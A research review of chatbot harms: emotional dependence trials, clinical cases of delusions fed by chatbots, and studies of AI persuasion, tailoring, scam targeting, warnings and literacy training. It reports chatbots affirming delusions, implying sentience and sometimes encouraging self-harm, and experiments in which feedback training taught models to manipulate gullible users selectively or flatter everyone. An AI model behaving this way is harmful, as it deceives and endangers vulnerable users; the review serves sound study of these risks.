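OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional dependence on chatbots in a randomised trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a text, neutral voice or emotionally engaging voice version, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured dependence, defined as feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

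| | Randomly assigned? | Result after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Yes | Less loneliness and dependence, at equal time of use |
| Personal instead of free topics | Yes | Slightly more loneliness, less dependence, at equal time of use |
| More minutes per day | No | More loneliness and dependence, less contact with people |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | No | More dependence |
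| Greater trust in the chatbot | No | More dependence |
| Greater age | No | More dependence |
| Strong tendency to attach to others | No | More loneliness |
| Avoidance of one's own emotions | No | More loneliness |

The traits in the table are possible risk factors, not established causes. Fang and colleagues analysed them after the fact, and they measured trust at the end of the study, by which time dependence on the chatbot may have led people to trust it more. The age result can't be extended to teenagers, because the participants were adults with an average age of 40.

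Even the randomised results need careful interpretation, because the researchers compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot. People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, but typed for only 4.4. At six minutes a day, the comparison is therefore between unusually keen text users and ordinary users of the engaging voice. Keener people might have become more dependent anyway, which would make text look worse than it is.

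Participants in the voice groups were randomly assigned a chatbot with a male or female voice, and those who heard the opposite gender to their own ended up lonelier and more dependent. If other researchers can repeat this result, it would be better evidence of a cause than the results for trust or attachment, because the voice was assigned at random.

Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots make people lonelier than they would otherwise be. Average loneliness fell slightly, but so did contact with other people, and the season could explain either change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) has a better design for this question because it randomly assigned people to three weeks of either the companion chatbot Replika or an activity without AI.

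Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Studies of people who already use companion chatbots include heavier use, but they lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion platform, twice. Sustained use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with people. But losing friends might also lead a person both to turn to a chatbot and to feel worse.

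Dependence and loneliness don't always go together. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no direct link between the length of users' sessions and their loneliness. Compulsive or harmful use was highest in two groups of users, lonely people who used chatbots moderately and people who depended on chatbots but felt fulfilled. Screening only for loneliness would miss the second group.

Companion chatbots can also relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which they did so more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen peer worked better than texting with a chatbot, although the peers had first met in person. Most of this relief is temporary, and heavy use could still do harm because months of evenings spent with a chatbot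 leave less time for friends, even if each evening feels less lonely.

### Delusions in clinical cases

Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases in which a chatbot seemed to feed a patient's delusions. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot from the previous three months. It had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies to questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers.

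Such cases usually have another possible cause. The girl also had a cold, a slight fever and a week of total insomnia. The man in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) had a drug-induced manic episode. A 19-year-old in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) believed that online media were sending him coded messages before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

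A chatbot can make an illness harder to treat even if it didn't cause the illness. Shah and Morrin report that a chatbot contradicted the medical advice their patient had received.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people, many of them from a support group, whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. An LLM labelled each message and agreed with human judgements about 78% of the time, so percentages based on its labels are approximate.

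Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, possibly because people who are more attached both write such messages and talk for longer.

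The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. Users expressed violent thoughts in another 82 messages, and the chatbots encouraged some of these thoughts. The paper gives the share as 33% in one place and 17% in another.

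None of these figures is a rate for chatbot users in general. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group, so we can't tell from their study whether chatbots flattered these people more than anyone else. In the logs, chatbots did agree, express attachment and elaborate on delusions in the same conversations, as we would expect if the proposed steps are right.

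### Signs of vulnerability in ordinary use

Severe cases are rare in ordinary conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really their own or act against their values. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

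Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations in the sample, or fewer than 1,500, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 1 in 300, or roughly 5,000, showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, users addressed it as "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions.

The rates are per conversation, not per person. If every conversation carried an independent risk of 1 in 1,000, about 26% of people who had 300 conversations in a year would have at least one that was severe. The true share is probably much lower because the same people are likely to have many of the severe conversations. The tool also rated each conversation separately, so it could miss a belief that grew over several weeks.

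Conversations with more vulnerable users tended to have more disempowerment potential. This fits the idea that vulnerability increases susceptibility, but the tool rated vulnerability and disempowerment potential from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could score highly on both. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others, so satisfaction ratings are a poor way to find people whom a chatbot is misleading.

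### Whether chatbots cause the harm

People at risk may seek out chatbots, which would make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 10,000 are prone to delusions, and that 20% of them, and nobody else, will have an episode this year whether or not they use chatbots. If 30% of the prone people use chatbots heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else, episodes will be almost four times as common among heavy users as among other people (0.59% against 0.16%).

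Some cases of psychosis after chatbot use will also be coincidental. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health, which means many people who become psychotic will have used one recently. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people have had delusions about the technology of their day for over a century. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the existing reports can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

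Unlike a radio or a satellite, however, a chatbot replies. In Aquilina's case, it supplied false information that the girl then had reason to build on. The transcripts are fairly good evidence that chatbots can shape what a delusion is about and make it more elaborate, but much weaker evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

Some people in distress benefit from chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial of adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which people who used a generative AI chatbot improved more than people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and the result may not apply to a general-purpose chatbot that agrees with a delusion. Still, keeping everyone with a mental illness away from chatbots would deprive some of them of help.

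Researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that might encourage their delusions. But they could randomly give half of a group of heavy chatbot users a version that agrees with them less. If that half then held fewer false beliefs and saw their friends more than the other half did, it would be hard to explain the difference by the kind of people who choose to use chatbots.

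## Tailoring messages and selecting targets

Someone who wants to influence people with AI can use what they know about those people to tailor the message to each person, choose which people to approach, or adapt to a person's replies during a conversation. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different messages, whereas choosing whom to approach can help even if everyone gets the same message, as long as it works better on some people than on others.

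### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans hold ten-minute text debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was told to use these details to argue more convincingly. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

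The table shows how each opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

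Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81), a smaller advantage than an 81% increase in odds suggests. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, reported that opinions moved only 0.14 points towards GPT-4's side when it had the data. In ordinary debates between humans, opinions moved 0.22 points away from the opponent's side, perhaps because participants convinced themselves by arguing for their own.

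Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data tests whether tailoring helps. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data raised the odds by 49%, with a confidence interval from −3% to +128% (p = 0.07). The original article had called this difference statistically significant because of a calculation error. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data out-argued ordinary people, but not that the data were the reason.

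The correction still concludes that GPT-4 used personal information better than humans did. That difference is borderline significant (p of about 0.05), based on a rough calculation from the published intervals. The human debaters also had to read and use the information under time pressure.

In the 2024 version, Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of agreeing more with their opponent (p = 0.02), while gender, age, ethnicity, education and employment made no significant difference. But this analysis combined human and AI opponents, so it can't show whether GPT-4 in particular was more persuasive with Republicans. Because the analysis tested six traits, one result like this could also easily be due to chance.

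### Small gains in large political experiments

Much larger experiments have found that tailoring adds very little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which had 76,977 British participants, the researchers tried three methods:

- They gave the LLM the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They trained LLMs on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details.
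- They used a second model, which had all of this information, to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies.

On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, an increase of about 5%. No tailoring method added more than one point. Telling the LLM to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. If the claims caused that gain, tailoring added about as much as one or two more claims.

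*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from tailoring in two American experiments, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on school education (1,819 people). GPT-4 argued against each participant's view in a generic message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of conversation. Most of these approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The smallest differences the experiments could reliably detect were about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as 0.43 points.

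Argyle and colleagues' analysis of the messages suggests that tailoring had so little effect because GPT-4's generic and tailored messages made largely the same core arguments. They differed in wording and presentation.

These results don't rule out that tailoring can work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say that their experiment, which found no gain from demographic tailoring, may give a lower bound on its effect because they tested only one LLM and one way of prompting it.

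### Preferring a message and acting on it

Tailoring looks more effective in studies that ask people how persuasive a message is. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. In one, people compared an iPhone ad written for extraverts with one written for introverts, and the more extraverted they were, the more they preferred the first.

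Matz and colleagues also ran a preregistered test in which each of 320 people saw only one version, because differences in style are easy to notice when two versions are side by side. People still rated a phone ad or political speech as more effective when it matched their personality or politics. But the match had no detectable effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

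*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings. People rated real political ads as more persuasive when the wording suited their openness to new experiences, which is weak evidence that the ads would change their opinions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites charity experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

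Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested whether tailoring affects donations. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six posts from cancer charities and could divide ten cents of real money among them or keep it. Some posts were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a very different person, and others were generic. Correct tailoring increased donations in only one experiment, and incorrect tailoring reduced them only in the other.

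A persuader with an unreliable profile could therefore do worse than one who sends everyone the same message. If q is the chance that the profile is right, tailoring beats a generic message when

q × gain from a correct profile > (1 − q) × loss from a wrong one

If a wrong guess loses as much as a correct one gains, a profile has to be right more than half the time for tailoring to help on average. If a wrong guess loses twice as much, the profile has to be right more than two thirds of the time. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) points out that even accurate tailoring can put people off if it seems invasive.

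### Personal beliefs, AI knowledge and AI experience

Age and gender may be too broad to be useful for tailoring, since two people of the same age can oppose a policy for different reasons. *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared tailoring by demographics with tailoring by beliefs. In the study, 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on the LLM DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot received each participant's demographic details, their beliefs about the food's risks, both or neither.

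Attitudes became more favourable in all groups, from an average of 3.8 to 4.6 on a seven-point scale. The chatbot with information on both demographics and beliefs did better than the one with neither, by 0.19 points (p = 0.03). Demographics alone added 0.06 points and beliefs alone added 0.11, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The generic chatbot was a strong baseline because every participant began by telling it their main concern, so it could respond to that concern without a profile. An LLM can do the same in most conversations, which helps explain why giving it someone's reasons in advance added so little in the British experiments.

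Xi and colleagues also found that two aspects of AI literacy, knowledge and experience, had opposite associations with persuasion among the 556 participants who were more worried about the food's risks. These participants' attitudes improved by 0.17 points more for each additional point of self-rated AI knowledge, but by 0.22 points less for each additional point of AI experience. In the full sample, only experience had a detectable association with persuasion.

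Xi and colleagues suggest that knowing how AI works makes people more receptive, while frequent use exposes them to its mistakes. The participants' starting attitudes offer a simpler explanation. Before the conversation, worried participants' attitudes were 0.52 points less favourable for each additional point of knowledge and 0.64 points more favourable for each additional point of experience. Both differences shrank by about a third after the conversation. If the chatbot moved everyone part of the way towards the same view, knowledge would appear to increase persuasion and experience would appear to reduce it, even if neither affected how people responded to the arguments.

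The study also had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the change could come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. 94% of participants had some college education, so the results may not apply to people with less schooling.

### Why tailoring helps phishing more

Tailoring nearly doubled the click rate for phishing emails at the Technical University of Braunschweig but improved political persuasion by about 5%. The difference makes sense because the two kinds of message face different obstacles.

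Persuasion experiments pay people to read the message, so tailoring the message can't help by attracting their attention. But a phishing email has to stand out in a crowded inbox and then seem like something the recipient might receive. An invitation to a conference in the recipient's field does both.

These advantages multiply. Suppose that 30% of recipients read a generic email and 20% of those readers find it plausible enough to click, so 6% of recipients click. If tailoring raises each share by two fifths, to 42% and 28%, the click rate nearly doubles, to 11.8%.

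Political persuaders also have to get people's attention outside the laboratory. Someone scrolling through social media might stop for an ad about their own town and ignore a generic one. Experiments that make everyone read the message don't measure this benefit, so they probably understate how much tailoring helps a campaign. But a political argument gains less from being plausible than a phishing email that has to pass for a message from a colleague.

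### Choosing whom to approach

A persuader who can't improve the message may still do better by sending it to the right people. The expected effect among those chosen is

average effect in the whole group + i·ρ·σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true effects, which measures how much the message's effect varies from person to person. ρ is the correlation between the persuader's predictions and those true effects, and it is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect predictions. The selection intensity, i, is how far the average prediction for the chosen people lies above the average for everyone, in standard deviations. If predictions follow a bell curve, choosing the top tenth gives i = 1.755.

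If someone's predicted effect is s standard deviations above average, their true effect is on average ρ·σ·s points above average. The average value of s among the chosen people is i, which gives the formula i·ρ·σ.

Suppose a chatbot moves opinions by 5 points on average, σ is 2 points and ρ is 0.3. Choosing the top tenth then adds 1.755 × 0.3 × 2, or about 1 point. The table applies this to a campaign that could reach 100,000 people.

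| People approached | i | Average effect, in points | Combined effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 5.0 | 500,000 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 5.5 | 274,000 |
| Top tenth | 1.755 | 6.1 | 61,000 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 6.6 | 6,600 |

Being selective about whom to target raises the effect per person but greatly reduces the total effect. It makes sense if each contact is expensive, as with human canvassers, but much less sense if an LLM can talk to another person for a few cents.

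The assumed values may also be too high. Few traits have reliably predicted who is persuaded more, and a ρ of 0.3 would mean predicting 9% of the variation in true effects. If everyone were persuaded by the same amount, σ would be 0 and selecting targets would gain nothing. Learning whom to choose is difficult because a campaign can't observe the chatbot's effect on any one person.

Selecting targets can help more in fraud than in persuasion. Almost nobody sends money to a scammer who has never contacted them, so a scammer can tell that the approach worked on anyone who pays. People's chances of paying may also vary enormously relative to the average. The proportional gain from selection is i·ρ·σ divided by the average effect. This gain is 21% in the persuasion example but can be several hundred per cent when a few people account for most of the payments.

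Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 people have a 10% chance of paying a scammer and everyone else has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A scammer who contacts everyone gets about 110 victims, or 1.1 per 1,000 contacts. Suppose the scammer instead has a list of 10,000 people that includes half of the 1,000 most susceptible. Contacting only the people on the list produces about 51 victims, or 5.1 per 1,000 contacts. If each victim loses $20,000, the average income per contact rises from $22 to $102.

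About 95% of the people on the list have almost no chance of paying, and its ρ is only about 0.23, lower than in the persuasion example. The list still works so well because σ is about nine times the average chance of paying. Lists of past victims, such as those that recovery scammers might use, could be profitable for the same reason.

But when AI conversations are cheap, fraudsters too have less reason to be selective, because contacting everyone in the example still produces twice as many victims. A target list is most useful when a human has to take over the conversation, or when each attempt could alert a bank or the police.

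### Adapting during a conversation

A chatbot can respond to what someone says without knowing anything about them beforehand. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model, but Argyle and colleagues found no consistent advantage for conversations. Even where conversations do better, it may be because a longer exchange has room for more facts rather than because the chatbot adapts.

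The British researchers came closer to testing adaptation. At each turn, an LLM drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive given everything said so far. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-source models, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial ones.

The open-source models also made about one more factual claim per conversation, which would explain only a small part of their gain. Some of the rest may come from adapting to the person, but the second model might also have picked replies that would have been more persuasive to anyone.

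Chatbots can also gather information that persuaders could use later. People often confide in chatbots, and Kellogg Insight notes that one could prompt users to reveal details that would help advertisers target them.

### How a model can learn to target gullible users

A model can learn to treat susceptible people differently without anyone telling it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained LLMs on ratings from simulated users, whom other LLMs played. Training repeated three steps:

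1. The model talked with simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.
3. The updated model talked with more users.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rated sound advice more highly, but a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

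This strategy earns the highest ratings. In a simplified case, giving everyone sound advice would please 98% of users, and giving everyone encouragement would please the other 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please them all. That is only two percentage points better than giving everyone sound advice, but training still produced this strategy.

Average scores can hide this behaviour. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in only some settings. In a separate travel-booking task, a model trained this way stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

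The users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were simulated and came with unusually clear clues. The result held even when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible. The experiment shows that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial chatbots do it.

### When the model can't tell users apart

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't identify which users want validation. They trained the LLM Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying the share (0% to 50%) who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

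The model became more likely to side with everyone. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the share of at-fault posters it endorsed rose by 3 to 4 points. With no validation-seekers, it stayed at about the original model's 34%.

Zhang and colleagues used signal detection theory to test whether the model had become worse at distinguishing people who were at fault from people who weren't. They counted endorsements of blameless posters as hits and endorsements of at-fault posters as false alarms. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to 50%, the model distinguished the two groups at least as well as before (d′ did not fall), but it endorsed both groups more often (c fell by 0.46 or 0.69, depending on which LLM judged the replies).

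Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong hardly helped at-fault posters. Endorsement rose by 11 percentage points among those who asked and by 13 points among those who did not.

When the users' goals were visible during training, the model instead behaved much as Williams and colleagues had found. It endorsed at least 96% of posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others.

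These results also come from simulated users, and mostly from one small model. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in publicly available models that other developers had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than the original models did. However, the developers had also changed other things, and a preregistered prediction about two of these models held for only one.

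Who is harmed may therefore depend on how much a model can infer about its users. In Zhang and colleagues' training conversations, a user's first message poorly predicted what they wanted. Real chatbots may have better clues, especially if they remember earlier conversations, and Williams and colleagues warn that memory could let a chatbot develop harmful behaviour specific to one user. With better memory, a chatbot that flatters everyone slightly could instead flatter a susceptible minority a great deal, though nobody has yet tested this with real users.

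## Warnings, labels and training

Users can't see how developers trained a chatbot, or whether it treats them differently from other people. Labels and warnings are meant to make up for this by giving users information when they need it, and user training by teaching them something they can use later.

Warnings, labels and training can make people better at telling good content from bad (a higher d′) or just make them more suspicious (a lower c), so that they reject more of both. An experiment on chatbots can distinguish these effects only if it includes honest chatbots as well as manipulative ones.

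### Labels that identify an AI

An AI label can reduce persuasion only if people discount messages they know an AI wrote. Early evidence on whether they do was mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, the label hardly mattered for messages tailored to the reader's personality. But both experiments relied on ratings of persuasiveness.

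In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this increase by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0), although 95% of the people who saw the label believed it.

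Older participants responded more negatively to the AI label than to the human one (by 3.1 points, p = 0.04), while education, party, knowledge of the policy and experience with AI made no detectable difference. The age result is only weak evidence that labels protect older people, because it was the only clear result among five traits and because the comparison was with messages attributed to a human expert, which most unlabelled messages are not.

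Labels are no more effective in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with an LLM that argued for one of 60 policies. The LLM had no information about what the participants had seen beforehand.

| What participants saw | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
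| The label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference because it gave people no new information. In all three groups, 98% or 99% of participants knew that they had talked to an AI. Labels might have more effect on people who don't know that something was made by AI, such as someone scrolling past a synthetic photograph, but this experiment didn't test that.

Even a label that reveals a commercial interest may not make people harder to persuade. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those who used a chatbot that promoted these titles, 61% picked one, compared with 22% of those who used an ordinary search engine. Marking the titles as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.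 Perhaps people don't mind that a book is sponsored if the chatbot has given them a good reason to read it.

### Warnings about persuasion

Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. People who saw it argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered. Outside a study, someone would have to make the chatbot's owner disclose its instructions truthfully.

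A warning may not need that much detail. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand showed some participants four sentences before a conversation with an LLM. These explained that LLMs can sound confident when wrong, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. The two experiments, one on housing policy and the other on 15 political topics, involved 3,208 Americans.

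Across both experiments, warnings cut opinion change by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), but that figure may overstate their effect. When Orchinik and Rand combined the results in points instead of percentages, warnings reduced opinion change by 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average change in the unwarned groups. The two calculations probably weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4-point average is very uncertain (0.5 to 16.3).

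In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the LLM would argue for. This specific warning reduced opinion change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2. The difference could easily be due to chance, but its margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the comparison can't show that the extra detail is useless. If general warnings do work nearly as well, they are far more practical, because nobody has to know which side a particular chatbot will argue for.

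General trust in AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 among people who saw a warning, a drop that could be due to chance. This suggests that the warnings did not make people distrust AI in general. The result doesn't show that people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones, because every LLM in the experiments was trying to persuade them.

Orchinik and Rand don't report in their main results whether the warnings worked better for people of a particular age or education. Like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, they measured opinions straight after the conversation, so we don't know how long the protection lasts or whether people would start to ignore a warning they saw every day. Warnings may also work less well when an AI argues about facts, since a warning made no detectable difference in the conspiracy-theory experiment in *Just the Facts*.

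### When a warning blocks good information

A warning can also stop people from learning something true. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among economists on some question, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to change their minds, with instructions not to make up evidence. Beforehand, participants saw one of four screens:

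- Nothing.
- A notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced.
- A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed.
- The same warning with details of the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and a photo of him with a politician from that party.

The even-handed notice made no detectable difference. The party warning reduced persuasion by 23% without the details about Altman and by 28% with them. Without any warning, 34% of participants completely gave up their misconception, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning.

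The strongest warning also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again. People who saw it stayed interested in the conversation and wrote and argued more, as people tend to when they feel an opponent is attacking their side.

The warnings worked about equally well regardless of people's party, how partisan they were, how much they trusted AI, or how much they knew about the topic. But the experiment had only about 540 people per group, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. Someone could also use the same kind of warning to discredit an accurate chatbot without saying anything false.

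Flagging manipulation as it happens might be more selective. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that names the manipulative tactics in a chatbot's messages, such as flattery or false scarcity, and explains what hidden goal they may serve. In an experiment with 488 people who sought advice from an LLM with a harmful hidden goal, those who used the interface shifted towards that goal 78% less than those who didn't.

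This is the largest reduction in any of these experiments, but the test was the most favourable. Every participant faced a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment measured only the equivalent of the hit rate. To learn how much good advice the flags would lead people to reject, researchers would have to give some participants an honest chatbot and let the interface make its usual mistakes. Smith and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated warnings could make people too sceptical of AI in general.

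The interface may also suit some people better than others. Smith and colleagues refined it after interviewing 12 people, who liked short tags under the messages but mostly ignored a side panel that listed every tactic. All 12 were between 22 and 35 and had a degree or were studying for one, so the design might not be simple enough for an 80-year-old, for example.

### Teaching people how AI works

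If ignorance of AI makes people susceptible, teaching them how it works should protect them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with LLMimic, a tutorial lasting about 15 minutes in which people act as an LLM in training. They predict the next word in a text, copy model answers and then choose the replies that people would rate most highly. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

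The 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money out of them by any means, and a third recommended hotels and prioritized certain ones. People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. The margin of error is wide (4% to 65%), and the payments were imaginary.

AI literacy didn't explain this result. The tutorial raised participants' ratings of their own AI literacy from 51 to 55 out of 70, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade (p = 0.72). Trust in AI didn't explain the result either, because the tutorial reduced trust no more than the video did, and trust didn't predict who was persuaded. Education and earlier experience with AI didn't predict this either, although a sample this small could hide a modest link.

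One explanation is that people judge their own knowledge poorly, so the questionnaire missed what they had learned. Another is that the tutorial worked as a warning. It included examples of manipulation and had participants pick persuasive messages for an LLM to produce, which would remind them that chatbots can be used this way. This would fit Orchinik and Rand's finding that a four-sentence warning can be enough. The useful knowledge may be that a chatbot might have an agenda. People can know this without understanding how LLMs work, and even those who understand LLMs well may not think of it during a conversation.

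The claim that knowledge protects people is therefore too broad. Scores on general AI literacy questionnaires have not reliably predicted who resists persuasion, even in an experiment where a literacy lesson helped.

The tutorial also seems to have reduced both good and bad persuasion, since fewer people donated to the charity and fewer paid the malicious chatbot, which only wanted their money. Fan and colleagues see signs of better judgement in the amounts. Among people who paid anything, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 against $61). But these figures leave out everyone who refused, so they compare small groups that may have differed in other ways. Fan and colleagues did not test whether the effect lasts.

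### Teaching people to spot synthetic images

Lessons on synthetic images usually point out visible errors, such as merged fingers or impossible reflections. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Each person then judged ten fake images and five real ones. The d′ and c values in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from group averages.

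| Lesson | Fakes called fake | Real images called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 16% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| Written tips | 69% | 17% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| Written tips with example images | 74% | 20% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Game of finding the errors | 66% | 19% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 16% | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| Explanation of how AI makes images | 64% | 16% | 1.37 | 0.31 |

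Only the two sets of tips significantly increased the share of fakes that people caught. Explaining how AI makes images did not, which is more evidence that background knowledge helps less than knowing what to look for.

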